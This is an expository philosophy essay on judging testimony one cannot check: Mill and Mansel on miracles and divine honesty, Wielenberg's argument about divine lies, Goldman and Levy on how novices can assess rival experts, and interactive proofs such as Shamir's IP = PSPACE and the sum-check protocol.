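The sign is very good evidence against the impostor. But the truthful being and the deceptive one were equally likely to produce it, so however impressive it is, it doesn't help the judge tell them apart. A judge who began by thinking the two equally likely can become certain that a higher power is speaking and still see only a 50% chance that it is honest. If the judge began by thinking truthful beings nine times as likely as deceptive ones, that chance would be 90%, but the added confidence would come from the judge's starting assumptions and not from the sign.

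### Mansel's answer

Mansel replied in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (1866) that his view did not make God's character a blank. We know God, he says, through qualities in created beings that are "analogous to, but not identical with, His own". He supports this by distinguishing between believing that something is so and conceiving how it is so. We cannot conceive how God can be both a person, which for us involves acting in time, and free from all conditions of time, but we can still believe that he is. Mansel also quotes early Christian writers to show that the view was not new. They include Augustine, who said that he used the word "just" for God because he could find no better one in human language, although God is beyond justice.

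This is a fair answer to the third step of Mill's argument as it stands. One quality can be a guide to another without being identical to it. We expect a loyal dog to stay with its owner, even though a dog's loyalty is not quite the same as a person's.

But Mansel needs the analogy to be close enough to assure us that God does not lie, yet so loose that we cannot object when a doctrine seems cruel. Joseph Butler listed things that no divine command could make right, and Mansel had quoted the list with approval. It includes both treachery and cruelty. Mansel could use it to argue that God does not lie, since deceiving people who trust you is a kind of treachery, but others could use it to object to doctrines that seem cruel.

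The difficulty is easiest to see if a single probability covers both matters. Suppose that if human standards apply to God, he always tells the truth and never reveals a cruel doctrine. If they do not apply, his answer to a yes-or-no question is right only half the time, and a cruel doctrine is as likely to appear in a genuine revelation as in a human invention. Two judges each start out 99% sure that a religion is genuine:

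- One is 95% sure that human standards apply. This judge can be 97.5% sure of any yes-or-no answer that God gives, but discovering one cruel doctrine will reduce the probability that the religion is genuine from 99% to about 83%.
- The other is only 50% sure that human standards apply. For this judge the cruel doctrine hardly matters, since the probability falls only to 98%, but even before finding it the judge could be no more than 75% sure of an answer from God.

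If the doctrine only seems cruel, as Mansel would say, then the judge's moral sense is too unreliable about God to support the belief that God would not lie. Mansel could answer this objection by showing that the analogy holds better for truthfulness than for mercy. But he would then have to know a good deal about God's character, and he argued against his critics that nobody does.

The exchange ended without agreement. Mansel published a rejoinder in 1867, and Mill wrote in a later preface that it added little to Mansel's earlier arguments and that Mansel's death had since ended the controversy.

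### A point to each side

Most readers have thought Mill won his argument with Mansel. Coope (2001), in *Good-bye to the problem of evil, hello to the problem of veracity*, argues that each man was right about something. Mansel was right that what makes a man good is not what makes God good, because standards of goodness vary with the kind of thing being judged. Coope takes this from Aristotle, who judged a thing by its *ergon*, its characteristic work. Sharpness makes a knife good, but not a pillow. On this account God is perfect because he is an intelligent agent who does supremely well what such agents do. Coope thinks this leads to the right solution to the problem of evil.

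As Mill saw, if God can be perfect without being good in the way a good man is good, his perfection no longer guarantees that he will tell us the truth. A good poker player, for example, is skilled at misleading the others at the table. Coope considers this a severe difficulty for revelation and says philosophers have not discussed it enough. He asks how we could know that what God seems to show us is not a mirage, put there for our own good or for the good of other creatures.

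His suggestion makes the problem harder, because the deceiver may mean well. People who tell a frightened child that an injection will not hurt are lying out of kindness. Even a judge with excellent evidence that a being was benevolent would therefore have to ask whether it might tell lies of this sort.

### Could God have a reason to lie?

Philosophers of religion have faced the same problem. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, traces it to William Rowe's 1979 argument from evil. Rowe gave the example of a fawn suffering in a forest fire. He argued that we can think of nothing that would justify God in permitting many such evils, so some of them are probably unjustified and God probably does not exist. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that even if God had a good reason, human beings could not expect to know it. His position became known as sceptical theism.

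An online draft, *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response*, explains the reply using the example of a garage. If you look in and see neither an elephant nor any insects, you can conclude that there is no elephant, but not that there are no insects, because you would probably have missed them. Sceptical theists think that we would probably miss God's reasons too, so our failure to see any doesn't show that there are none.

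In 2010, in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, Erik Wielenberg turned this reply against believers who rely on revelation. His argument has four premises:

1. Our failure to see a reason that would justify God in doing something does not show that he has no such reason.
2. This is as true of lying as it is of permitting evil, so we cannot tell how likely it is that God has a good reason to lie to us.
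3. A perfectly good God could lie if he had a good enough reason.
4. If we cannot tell how likely it is that a speaker is lying, and we have only the speaker's word for a claim, we do not know that the claim is true.

So nobody can know anything solely because God has said it. An important example is the Christian belief that everyone who believes in Christ will have eternal life, which nobody can find out by other means before they die. Believers who say we cannot understand God's reasons for allowing suffering, but assume he has no reason to mislead us, appear to apply their scepticism only where it suits them.

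Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, challenges the second premise's parallel between lying and permitting evil. He claims that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' argument against Rowe, so they can keep their own and reject Wielenberg's. One difference is that a sceptical theist answering Rowe only has to show that not seeing a reason for permitting an evil is weak evidence that there is none, while Wielenberg has to show that our ignorance destroys a trust we would otherwise be entitled to. People seldom decide whether to trust a friend by listing all the reasons the friend might have to lie.

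In a 2012 reply, Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson reject the fourth premise, denying that the chance of a lie prevents knowledge. They grant that God may be lying, but hold that, other things being equal, he would tell us only the truth. They point out that we still accept what people say, even though people have deceived us before and we often cannot tell when they are doing it. They see no reason to treat God differently.

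*Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* answers that "other things being equal" has two meanings. If we say that cats live for more than six years, other things being equal, we mean that most cats do, and we can predict that a particular cat will. But if we say that John would be naked at home, other things being equal, we may mean only that he prefers it. He may almost never do it, because he lives with people who are easily offended. If God's truthfulness is like John's preference, it gives us no reason to think that God usually tells the truth. If it is like the lifespan of cats, it is a prediction about what God generally does, and sceptical theists say that we cannot make such predictions.

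The draft also rejects the comparison with other people. We have long experience of people telling the truth, and we know roughly what reasons they have for lying. Sceptical theism removes both kinds of support in the case of God. This seems right about the reasons but is less clear about experience, because someone might count how often God's past statements turned out true without understanding why he made them.

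In *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, Law (2014) examined the replies by Segal and by McBrayer and Swenson, sided with Wielenberg, and developed two more arguments for the same conclusion.

**Denying that a good God could lie.** A believer might instead hold that lying is always wrong, and so reject the third premise. Wielenberg has argued that God could be permitted, or even obliged, to deceive people. An absolute ban on lying would settle the matter only for someone who is sure that a rule of human morality binds God without exception, which Mansel could not say. The ban would also have to cover disguises and well-chosen silences, since people can mislead each other without making false statements.

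Several sceptical theists have tried to limit their first premise to what they need to answer Rowe. Michael Bergmann holds only that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, and the connections between them, are representative of all there are. Perry Hendricks holds that when God permits an evil, we have no good reason to think that its apparent value resembles its actual value. Neither claim implies that we cannot know whether God is honest. Wielenberg now finds this defence plausible and admits that he was mistaken to use sceptical theism to argue for a real chance that God is deceiving believers about eternal life.

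### Wielenberg's second argument

Wielenberg still holds the conclusion, but he now argues from the amount of unexplained evil in the world. If we could explain every evil except the death of one fawn, he says, we could reasonably assume that God had a good reason for that one too. But if God exists and there are a vast number of evils we cannot explain, the best explanation is that we understand very little of why God does anything. Wielenberg calls this view opaque theism. An infant may know that her mother wants her to be healthy and still have no idea why her mother is letting someone stick a needle in her. In the same way, people might know God's ultimate goals without being able to predict what he will do to achieve them.

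The other half of the argument is that God, as Christian scripture describes him, has already deceived people about the future. Wielenberg's main new example comes from Matthew 24, where Jesus describes the end of the age to his disciples as if they will see it, and says that their generation will not pass away before it happens. Early Christians expected it in their lifetimes, but it did not come. Wielenberg thinks the most natural reading for a Christian is that Jesus deceived the disciples, perhaps so that they would live as if the end could come at any moment. He adds that Jesus looked like an ordinary man, and that his cry on the cross, asking why God had forsaken him, must have convinced those who heard it that something had gone wrong.

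Wielenberg concludes from these two premises that God's word about the future does not give us knowledge of it. He compares the believer to a café customer, who may normally assume that the waiter will not poison the coffee. But if the waiter had poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons that nobody could discover, the customer could no longer assume that the coffee was not poisoned or that the waiter was telling the truth. The argument removes the support that God's word would otherwise have given his promises, but it does not show that they are false or even improbable.

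Wielenberg says his argument needs two premises, that God has deceived people and that we don't understand God's reasons. If we understood the reasons for past deceptions, we might notice that God deceived people only in a certain kind of situation and trust him in others. If God's reasons were hidden but he had never deceived anybody, we might infer from experience that he was reliable.

A Christian can resist Wielenberg's argument at several points. Many read Matthew 24 differently. Some hold that the events Jesus described have already happened, and others that they are still to come and that he never meant they would happen in the disciples' lifetimes. Wielenberg finds both readings unnatural, but someone who accepts either has no deception about the future to explain in this passage. People who think Jesus was simply wrong also have no deception to explain, although for them the problem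 becomes his knowledge rather than his honesty. The disguise and the cry are weaker examples for Wielenberg because neither is a false statement about the future.

The strongest form of the final step is also doubtful. Wielenberg points out that Jesus correctly predicted that Peter would deny him, and says we cannot know whether the promise of eternal life is like that prediction or like the one about the end of the age. But not knowing which it is like does not make the two equally likely. A customer who learned that the waiter had poisoned one cup in a thousand would be right to leave, but also right to think that any particular cup was probably safe. So a mixed record may deprive believers of knowledge while leaving them some evidence.

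### What would count as evidence of honesty

None of these replies shows that a sign of power can establish honesty by itself, so Mill's main point stands. McBrayer and Swenson instead support God's honesty with a general claim that God tends to be truthful, and those who say that God cannot lie support it with a moral argument.

The same is true of signs of knowledge. The prophet in Deuteronomy correctly predicts a wonder, so he or whoever sent him may well know things that his audience does not. That makes him less likely to mislead them by mistake, but not less likely to mislead them on purpose. Someone who knows more than the judge can also more easily tell lies that the judge will never detect. Replacing "powerful" with "well informed" in the calculation above would not change any of the numbers.

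A claimant's own assurance of honesty is no better, because an honest being and a deceptive one would both give it. This is a particular problem for sceptical theists. Many of them concede that we cannot infer God's goodness from the order of nature or people's happiness, since we do not know what else a full account would include, but they say there are other ways to learn that God is good. If one of those ways is revelation, believers must already trust God's word before they can use it to show that it is trustworthy. Locke's natural theology avoids this circle, but a judge who relies on it must also count a doctrine that offends human ideas of goodness as evidence against the revelation.

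Maurice's suggestion about the works of Jesus is more modest. Suppose the judge is certain that a powerful being sent the messenger, and thinks the being is equally likely to be truthful or deceptive. The messenger then spends years healing the sick. If 80% of truthful beings would do this through their messengers, but only 40% of deceptive ones would, the probability that the being is truthful rises from 50% to about 67%. A display of power alone could not have raised it. But the 40% figure is hard to justify, because a deceiver who wanted people's trust might heal the sick to gain it. If 80% of deceivers would do so too, the probability would stay at 50%. The healing is good evidence of honesty only if it requires a deceiver to give something up or defeats the deceiver's purpose, so the judge needs some idea of what a deceiver would be trying to achieve.

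## How a layperson can assess experts without understanding them

A patient choosing between two doctors is in an easier position than someone listening to a prophet, because the patient knows roughly what a dishonest doctor would want, can ask other doctors, and will often find out later whether the treatment worked. Philosophers have asked how much a layperson can learn this way without learning medicine.

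### The doctor and the pretender

Goldman traces the problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does. His example is telling a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Testing a doctor with questions about health takes enough medical knowledge to check the answers, so the people who can run the test have less need of a doctor than the people who cannot.

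In Goldman's version, a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe, if either. It doesn't help to follow the rule, held by the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, that we may accept what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. That rule would entitle the novice to believe each expert, and they can't both be right. Goldman argued that novices can sometimes have good reasons for preferring one expert. He was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts but that their trust is always blind. Goldman listed five places to look for such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

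### Arguments as a performance

Novices can sometimes hear two opposing experts argue. Goldman uses the term "direct argumentative justification" for cases where listeners accept a conclusion because they can see that the premises are true and support it. A novice can rarely do this, because most of the premises come from the expert's field and the other expert disputes them.

In indirect argumentative justification, the novice uses the experts' performance in a debate to judge who knows more. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal whenever the other presents evidence, but the other never manages to rebut anything in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can still infer that the first expert probably knows the subject better, because that would explain the performance. The novice can then infer that this expert is more likely to be right.

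The first of these inferences is weaker, because preparation can explain the same performance. Goldman admits that quick and fluent answers are poor evidence, since lawyers coach their witnesses. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, adds that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert has no real answer. A listener who cannot follow the content will count these replies as rebuttals.

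If the better expert wins 80% of unrehearsed debates, a win has a likelihood ratio of 4. If coaching lowers that to 55%, the ratio is only about 1.2. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. In such a dispute, a win would be evidence that the winner is the lesser expert. Researchers who ask a weak judge to choose between two debating AI systems face a similar difficulty.

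### Counting the experts who agree

If nine out of ten doctors recommend the same drug, a patient has an obvious reason to take it. American courts have judged scientific testimony in a similar way, by asking whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. This was the governing test from 1923 to 1993, and the Supreme Court's later test still includes acceptance and peer review among its criteria.

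Goldman objects that counting experts can mislead a layperson when the experts have not reached their opinions separately. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The disciples are as accurate as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from their agreement. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases a non-discriminating reflector.

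Suppose a novice thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the first expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first endorsement makes the claim 80% probable. The effect of a second endorsement depends on how the second expert reached it.

| What the second expert does | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Probability of the claim after both endorse it |
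|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the first 40% of the time, and otherwise gives no opinion | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Looks for mistakes in the first expert's reasons | 90% | 60% | about 86% |
| Studies the question separately and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | about 94% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If a guru and nine disciples endorse a claim, and two experts who are each as reliable as the guru work separately and reject it, the probability that the claim is true is 20%. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on the leaders of their movement.

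The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices might treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often learn from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He says that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples meant to make it plausible are unconvincing.

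A guru's followers can help a novice judge whether the guru is right. Suppose half of all gurus are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time. A novice who knows nothing else can then be 70% sure of what a guru says. Suppose also that each potential follower has an 80% chance of joining a good guru and a 20% chance of joining a bad one. Learning that a guru has one follower raises the novice's confidence in the guru's claim from 70% to 82%, even though the follower has never looked at the evidence for it.

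Strictly speaking, this follower is not a non-discriminating reflector, because people who choose good gurus will more often agree with a guru who is right. Goldman's algebra is still correct, but it does not show that a follower's opinion is worthless. But the followers can only tell the novice how good the guru is, so no number of them could raise the probability above 90%. If they chose the guru for his charm, their agreement would not raise it at all.

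Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts, but he thinks Goldman's principle points to something important. He explains it using economists' work on information cascades, in which people who decide one after another start to copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Later agreement then adds very little evidence, however many people join in.

### Credentials

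Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement. The people who award it judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. This is good evidence of expertise if they are right about those methods and facts, but if they share a mistake, the candidate has probably learned it too. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very much in doubt.

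Laypeople may also misread a credential. Guerrero notes that some institutions exist only to make people look qualified, and that professional bodies are often slow to expel their members. An expert may use a genuine qualification in one subject to claim authority in another that looks the same to a layperson. Credentials still help with Socrates' problem, because most people who pretend to be doctors do not have a medical degree, but they help much less with Goldman's, where both experts may have doctorates.

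### Experts with something to gain

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other is easier to believe. Interests can also distort a sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

The gap does not prove bias, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But a novice can still use it to estimate how weak the evidence from a favourable company-funded study may be. Suppose half the drugs in each group were poor. Since 95% of company-funded studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion, at least 90% of those on poor drugs must have done so too. Such a study then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1 in favour of the drug, compared with up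 to about 4.2 for a nonprofit study that avoids an unfavourable conclusion.

This source is less useful when everyone has an interest. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to win funding, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. Guerrero thinks such conflicts of interest are normal. He uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations in which an expert and a layperson both know that the expert knows more, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. Examples include voters listening to politicians and customers talking to mechanics. Telling a customer that the mechanic profits from repairs does little good, because the customer already knows.

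Guerrero separates four questions that a layperson might need to answer:

- Is this person an expert in the subject?
- Is this person more of an expert than a rival?
- Does this person believe what they are saying?
- Is this particular statement likely to be reliable?

Credentials are mainly useful for answering the first question. They can help with the second but are barely relevant to the third. Miracles offered as evidence for a revelation had the same weakness.

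One remedy is to give the expert something to lose. Guerrero recalls a story about the officials responsible for making sure China Southern Airlines was ready for the year 2000 computer bug, who were in the air when the date changed. An official who knew the systems were faulty would have had a strong reason to stay on the ground, so the flight was good evidence that the officials believed their own assurances, though weaker evidence that they were right.

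Rewards and penalties also require a result that laypeople can observe, and experts may pursue that result instead of the goal it is supposed to measure. For example, executives whose pay depends on the share price have sometimes committed fraud to raise the price.

### Records that a novice can check

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. One objection is that novices who cannot judge claims in an expert's field should not be able to judge the expert's past claims either. Goldman answers that a claim can be impossible for a novice to check at one time and easy to check at another. Few people alive in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

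A novice can check repairs the same way, since a driver who has no idea how to fix a car can tell that it now starts. If somebody repeatedly picks the right treatment from thousands of possibilities, luck is a poor explanation, and the novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge, even without knowing what it is. If experts with a good record of predictions or repairs train students or vouch for colleagues, the novice has some reason to trust those people too.

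Goldman accepts that novices rarely have the records they need. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. Even when a novice can see that an expert succeeded, the success may not support the claim being judged. Levy points out that new brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. To check the advice properly, a driver would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

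In public disputes, experts may disagree about what the track record is. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries. Other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall during recessions. If researchers cannot settle how many people an event killed, novices will struggle to say whose predictions about it came true. It is even harder to judge whether success on checkable claims is good evidence that an expert is right about claims nobody can ever check.

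### Can novices apply the criteria?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful, arguing in 2011 that citizens who cannot judge the science can still judge who is reliable, so a democracy can depend on experts without losing its legitimacy. As Levy describes it, her "hierarchy of expertise" gives more weight to the testimony of people who rank higher, rising from those with an undergraduate degree, through those with a master's degree or a doctorate, to active researchers and then to winners of major grants and awards. Anderson thought that a simple Google search would turn up these credentials.

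She also proposed criteria of honesty and epistemic responsibility, the latter being roughly whether a person handles evidence and criticism properly. Guerrero's longer list of similar warning signs includes plagiarism, misleading quotation, refusing to share data, avoiding peer review, and repeating a claim after a public refutation without answering it. A novice may be able to confirm some of these, such as a proven case of plagiarism. Others require more knowledge, because the experts' disagreement may be about whether someone has really answered a refutation.

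Johnny Brennan doubted in 2020 that novices could apply such criteria well. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers him an expert speaking outside his field, but asks, "how is a novice supposed to know that?" Levy thinks the case is harder than Brennan suggests, because climate science draws on physics, so a novice can't tell whether Happer is outside his field just from knowing that he is a physicist.

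Brennan suggests that novices should also examine how they judge experts. This might help someone who notices that they check only one side's funding, but it would not help them find the boundary between physics and climate science.

### The expertise needed to judge experts

Levy agrees that people use criteria like these and that they often help. But he denies that the criteria can answer Hardwig's worry that lay trust has no grounds, as Goldman wanted them to. To do that, they would have to distinguish a novice who trusts the right experts for good reasons from one who does not. His argument has five main steps.

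1. In a lasting dispute, both sides can usually appear to meet the criteria. Both have confident speakers, doctorates and supporters, and each accuses the other of having corrupt motives.
2. Deciding which side really meets them takes knowledge of the field. Scientists depend on one another all the time, for example, and only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink.
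3. Experts who pass judgement on disputes outside their own field are unreliable. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing, and learning that a judgement came from it is a reason to stop relying on that judgement.
4. Novices who try to settle such a dispute by applying the criteria are also judging matters outside their competence, and they have even less relevant training.
5. So the judgements they reach in this way do not give them the justification that Goldman hoped for.

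According to Levy, people in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people those universities employ, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust different people. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly when they trust someone their source introduces as an expert. If they end up with different beliefs, the reason need not be that one group failed to check credentials.

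A calculation illustrates Levy's point. Suppose a healthy field gets a yes-or-no question right 95% of the time, while a field suffering from groupthink is right only half the time. Two novices, both undecided on the question, learn that nearly all the experts in a field agree on an answer. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that the field suffers from groupthink, so she should be 86% confident in the answer. The second puts that chance at 90%, so he should be only about 55% confident. Both have applied the test of agreement correctly, but their confidence differs because they trusted the field to different degrees beforehand, and they cannot use the test to determine whose level of trust was right.

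The example also suggests a limit to Levy's argument. The first novice has a fairly good reason to accept the answer without knowing how independent the experts are, so doubt about a criterion weakens the evidence but does not make it worthless. Levy can accept this, since he says that extending trust adds some value. He would deny only that this shows the first novice trusts better than the second.

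Sometimes a novice also has a reason to think that a field is not ruled by groupthink, such as having seen it predict eclipses or land spacecraft. Levy replies that disputes with such clear records tend not to last, because people usually use the records to settle them. This is plausible, but it means that a survey of lasting disputes will make the criteria look worse than they are, because it leaves out the disputes they helped settle. Levy's argument is convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, but less convincing for choosing a mechanic.

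### What institutions can add

Levy concludes that philosophers should spend less time advising novices and more time improving the signals that reach them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges to substitute for personal reputation. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He warns that whoever controls these arrangements might abuse them.

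Croce and Marsili argue in *Misplaced trust in expertise* that many people who believe debunked claims do respect expertise but have chosen the wrong expert. They point out that 76% of American adults had at least a good deal of confidence in scientists at the beginning of 2016, and 77% did in 2021. Persuading people to trust experts more would therefore not be enough. Besides fake experts, who lack the knowledge they claim, they describe "rogue experts", who are competent in a field but repeatedly make claims in it without adequate evidence. They give the example of Robert Malone, who contributed to early research on mRNA vaccines and, by their account, later misreported data on the vaccines' side effects. His qualifications are real, so a layperson who checks them may still be misled.

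Croce and Marsili do not consider experts unreliable just for being wrong or disagreeing with their colleagues. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported seeing canals on Mars. He was wrong, but his claim was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell then insisted that intelligent aliens had dug the canals, which the evidence did not support. Most newspaper readers could not have told which astronomer was keeping to the evidence.

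Keren (2025), in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, explains why a person's general standing in a field doesn't establish their authority on a particular question. That authority also depends on whether their belief about the question is well founded. A credential is much better evidence of expertise in the field than of authority on the question.

Keren also sees a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on that person's authority. On the account he assumes, believing on authority means letting the expert's judgement replace one's own reasons about the question. Someone who keeps weighing an expert's statement against other evidence may be relying on the expert sensibly, but is not believing on authority. Keren thinks laypeople can meet these challenges partly through the division of labour between themselves and experts.

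Guerrero proposes dividing that labour through a public database of experts that lists their credentials, past successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty, with a neutral body to check the entries. Courts and journalists could then draw experts at random from those with suitable records, which would prevent a lawyer or an editor from searching for the one specialist who says what they want to hear. Asking a hundred randomly chosen experts would also show whether most of the field or almost nobody agreed with a confident witness.

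A computer simulation gives some support to the idea of pooling records. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used the answers of 376 Americans who had judged how probable 1,200 general knowledge claims were, half of them true. Each participant became a simulated agent with an urn, which at first held one ticket for every agent. In each round, an agent did the following:

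1. It picked a claim at random and drew a ticket to choose an informant.
2. Once the true answer was revealed, it compared its own error with the informant's. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).
3. It added a ticket for the informant if the informant had done better, and otherwise a ticket for itself.

For example, if a claim is true, an informant who gave it a probability of 80% scores 0.04 and beats an informant who gave it 60% and scores 0.16.

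Over many rounds, the agents increasingly consulted those who were most accurate across all the claims. When Douven and Kriegeskorte pooled the urns so that agents could benefit from each other's experience, the group found its best members faster and more accurately. The agents never reasoned about who was reliable, but the tickets served as a rough tally of past successes. Pooling helps because a single novice consults any one expert only a few times, while a community may have done so thousands of times.

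Douven and Kriegeskorte say they aim to explain how such trust can arise, not when it is justified. Their agents learn the true answer after every consultation, and no informant changes an answer to win trust. Real novices often lack both advantages. Douven and Kriegeskorte compare the pooled urn to leaderboards and citation indexes. A leaderboard for weather forecasts is scored against the actual weather, but a citation index records what other researchers thought worth citing, so mistaken work can rank highly if they all share the mistake.

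The same limit applies to Guerrero's database, as he partly acknowledges. A random sample protects against a lawyer who picks a convenient witness, but not against a bias shared by the whole field. Laypeople would also have to decide whether to trust the people who run the database, and those who most distrust universities might distrust it as well. Still, judging one institution that serves many people and publishes its results would be easier than judging a new expert for every question. If people could later check many of the answers it endorsed, even those who initially distrusted it would have some evidence about whether to change their minds.

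## Proofs that can be checked without being understood

Laypeople often have to wait for events to show which expert was right. Some claims can be tested sooner, because an answer that is hard to find can be easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051 takes 23 divisions if the primes are tried in order, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

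The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors grows with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A computer can check their answer in far less than a second.

This is a counterexample to the stronger premise in Mansel's dilemma, that whoever can verify a truth could also have discovered it. Mansel's defenders could reply that, with unlimited time, anyone who can check an answer can also find it by trying every candidate. That is true of factoring, but it doesn't save the dilemma, which depends on what people could have found in the time they had.

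If a stranger in 1858 had produced the two 125-digit factors of Boudot's number, a clerk could have confirmed the answer with about 15,600 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The clerk would then have had excellent evidence, drawn entirely from the content of the claim, that the stranger had some way of finding factors that nobody else had.

The evidence would be worthless if the stranger had chosen the number, since anybody can pick two primes and multiply them. The economist William Stanley Jevons did this in 1874. He published the number 8,616,460,799 and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know its factors, which are 89,681 and 96,079. Others found them within a few decades. A judge who uses a hard problem as a test should therefore choose the problem, and be cautious about declaring that no human could solve it. Even solving it fairly shows only that the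 claimant has an unusual ability, which need not come from God.

### Questioning a stronger prover

The two factors are a complete proof that a judge can check alone. For many other claims, a complete proof would be too long for anybody to read. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a way round this, in which the verifier asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random.

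A common illustration uses a colour-blind verifier and two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out. The prover has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls are indistinguishable, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. By repeating the test, the verifier can become almost certain that the balls differ without ever seeing the difference. He cannot tell from this test that the difference is colour, because a scratch on one ball would also let the prover pass.

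An interactive proof must have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability. The greatest such probability is the soundness error.

The verifier must also be fast, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The definition does not limit the prover's computing power or assume that the prover is honest.

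The designer of an interactive proof can calculate an upper limit on how often even the best possible impostor will succeed, whereas a judge who sees a miracle can only guess how many impostors could have produced it. This also deals with Mill's problem of the powerful deceiver, at least for the statement under test. In the test with the balls, for example, a deceiver's power doesn't help if there is no difference between the balls to detect.

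### Chess on a very large board

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE contains those a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long the calculation takes.

One example is chess played on a board of any size, with a limit on the number of moves that grows no faster than a fixed power of the board's size. Without such a limit the problem is harder, and the theorem is not known to cover it. Suppose a strong player claims that White can force a win from a certain position. This means White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another such move, and so on until White wins.

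A complete written proof would need an answer to every possible reply. With 30 replies at each of 40 turns, there are more than 10^59 lines of play. The weak player could defend the position as Black, but losing would prove little. The strong player would probably win from a bad position too, just as a well-coached expert may win a debate.

Shamir's method turns the claim into arithmetic. A winning position for White counts as 1 and any other position as 0. "Every reply leads to a win" becomes a product, because a product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1. "Some move leads to a win" becomes, for two moves with values a and b, the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These formulas can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, though such numbers don't represent board positions. The verifier picks numbers like these at random and asks the prover for the results. A prover who has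 lied about the original position then almost always has to keep lying, until the verifier reaches a claim small enough to check directly.

At the end, the weak player can be nearly certain that White has a forced win without knowing a good first move. But the theorem assumes a prover that can carry out the enormous calculation, and no existing machine could do this for a large board.

### A sum the verifier never adds up

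The main ingredient of Shamir's proof is the sum-check protocol, which he took from work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. A small case fits on a page. Let

g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy,

and let all arithmetic be modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 9 when x and y each range over 0 and 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6.

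Here the verifier could add the four numbers itself. With 60 variables there would be more than a billion billion numbers to add, but the protocol would take only 60 rounds.

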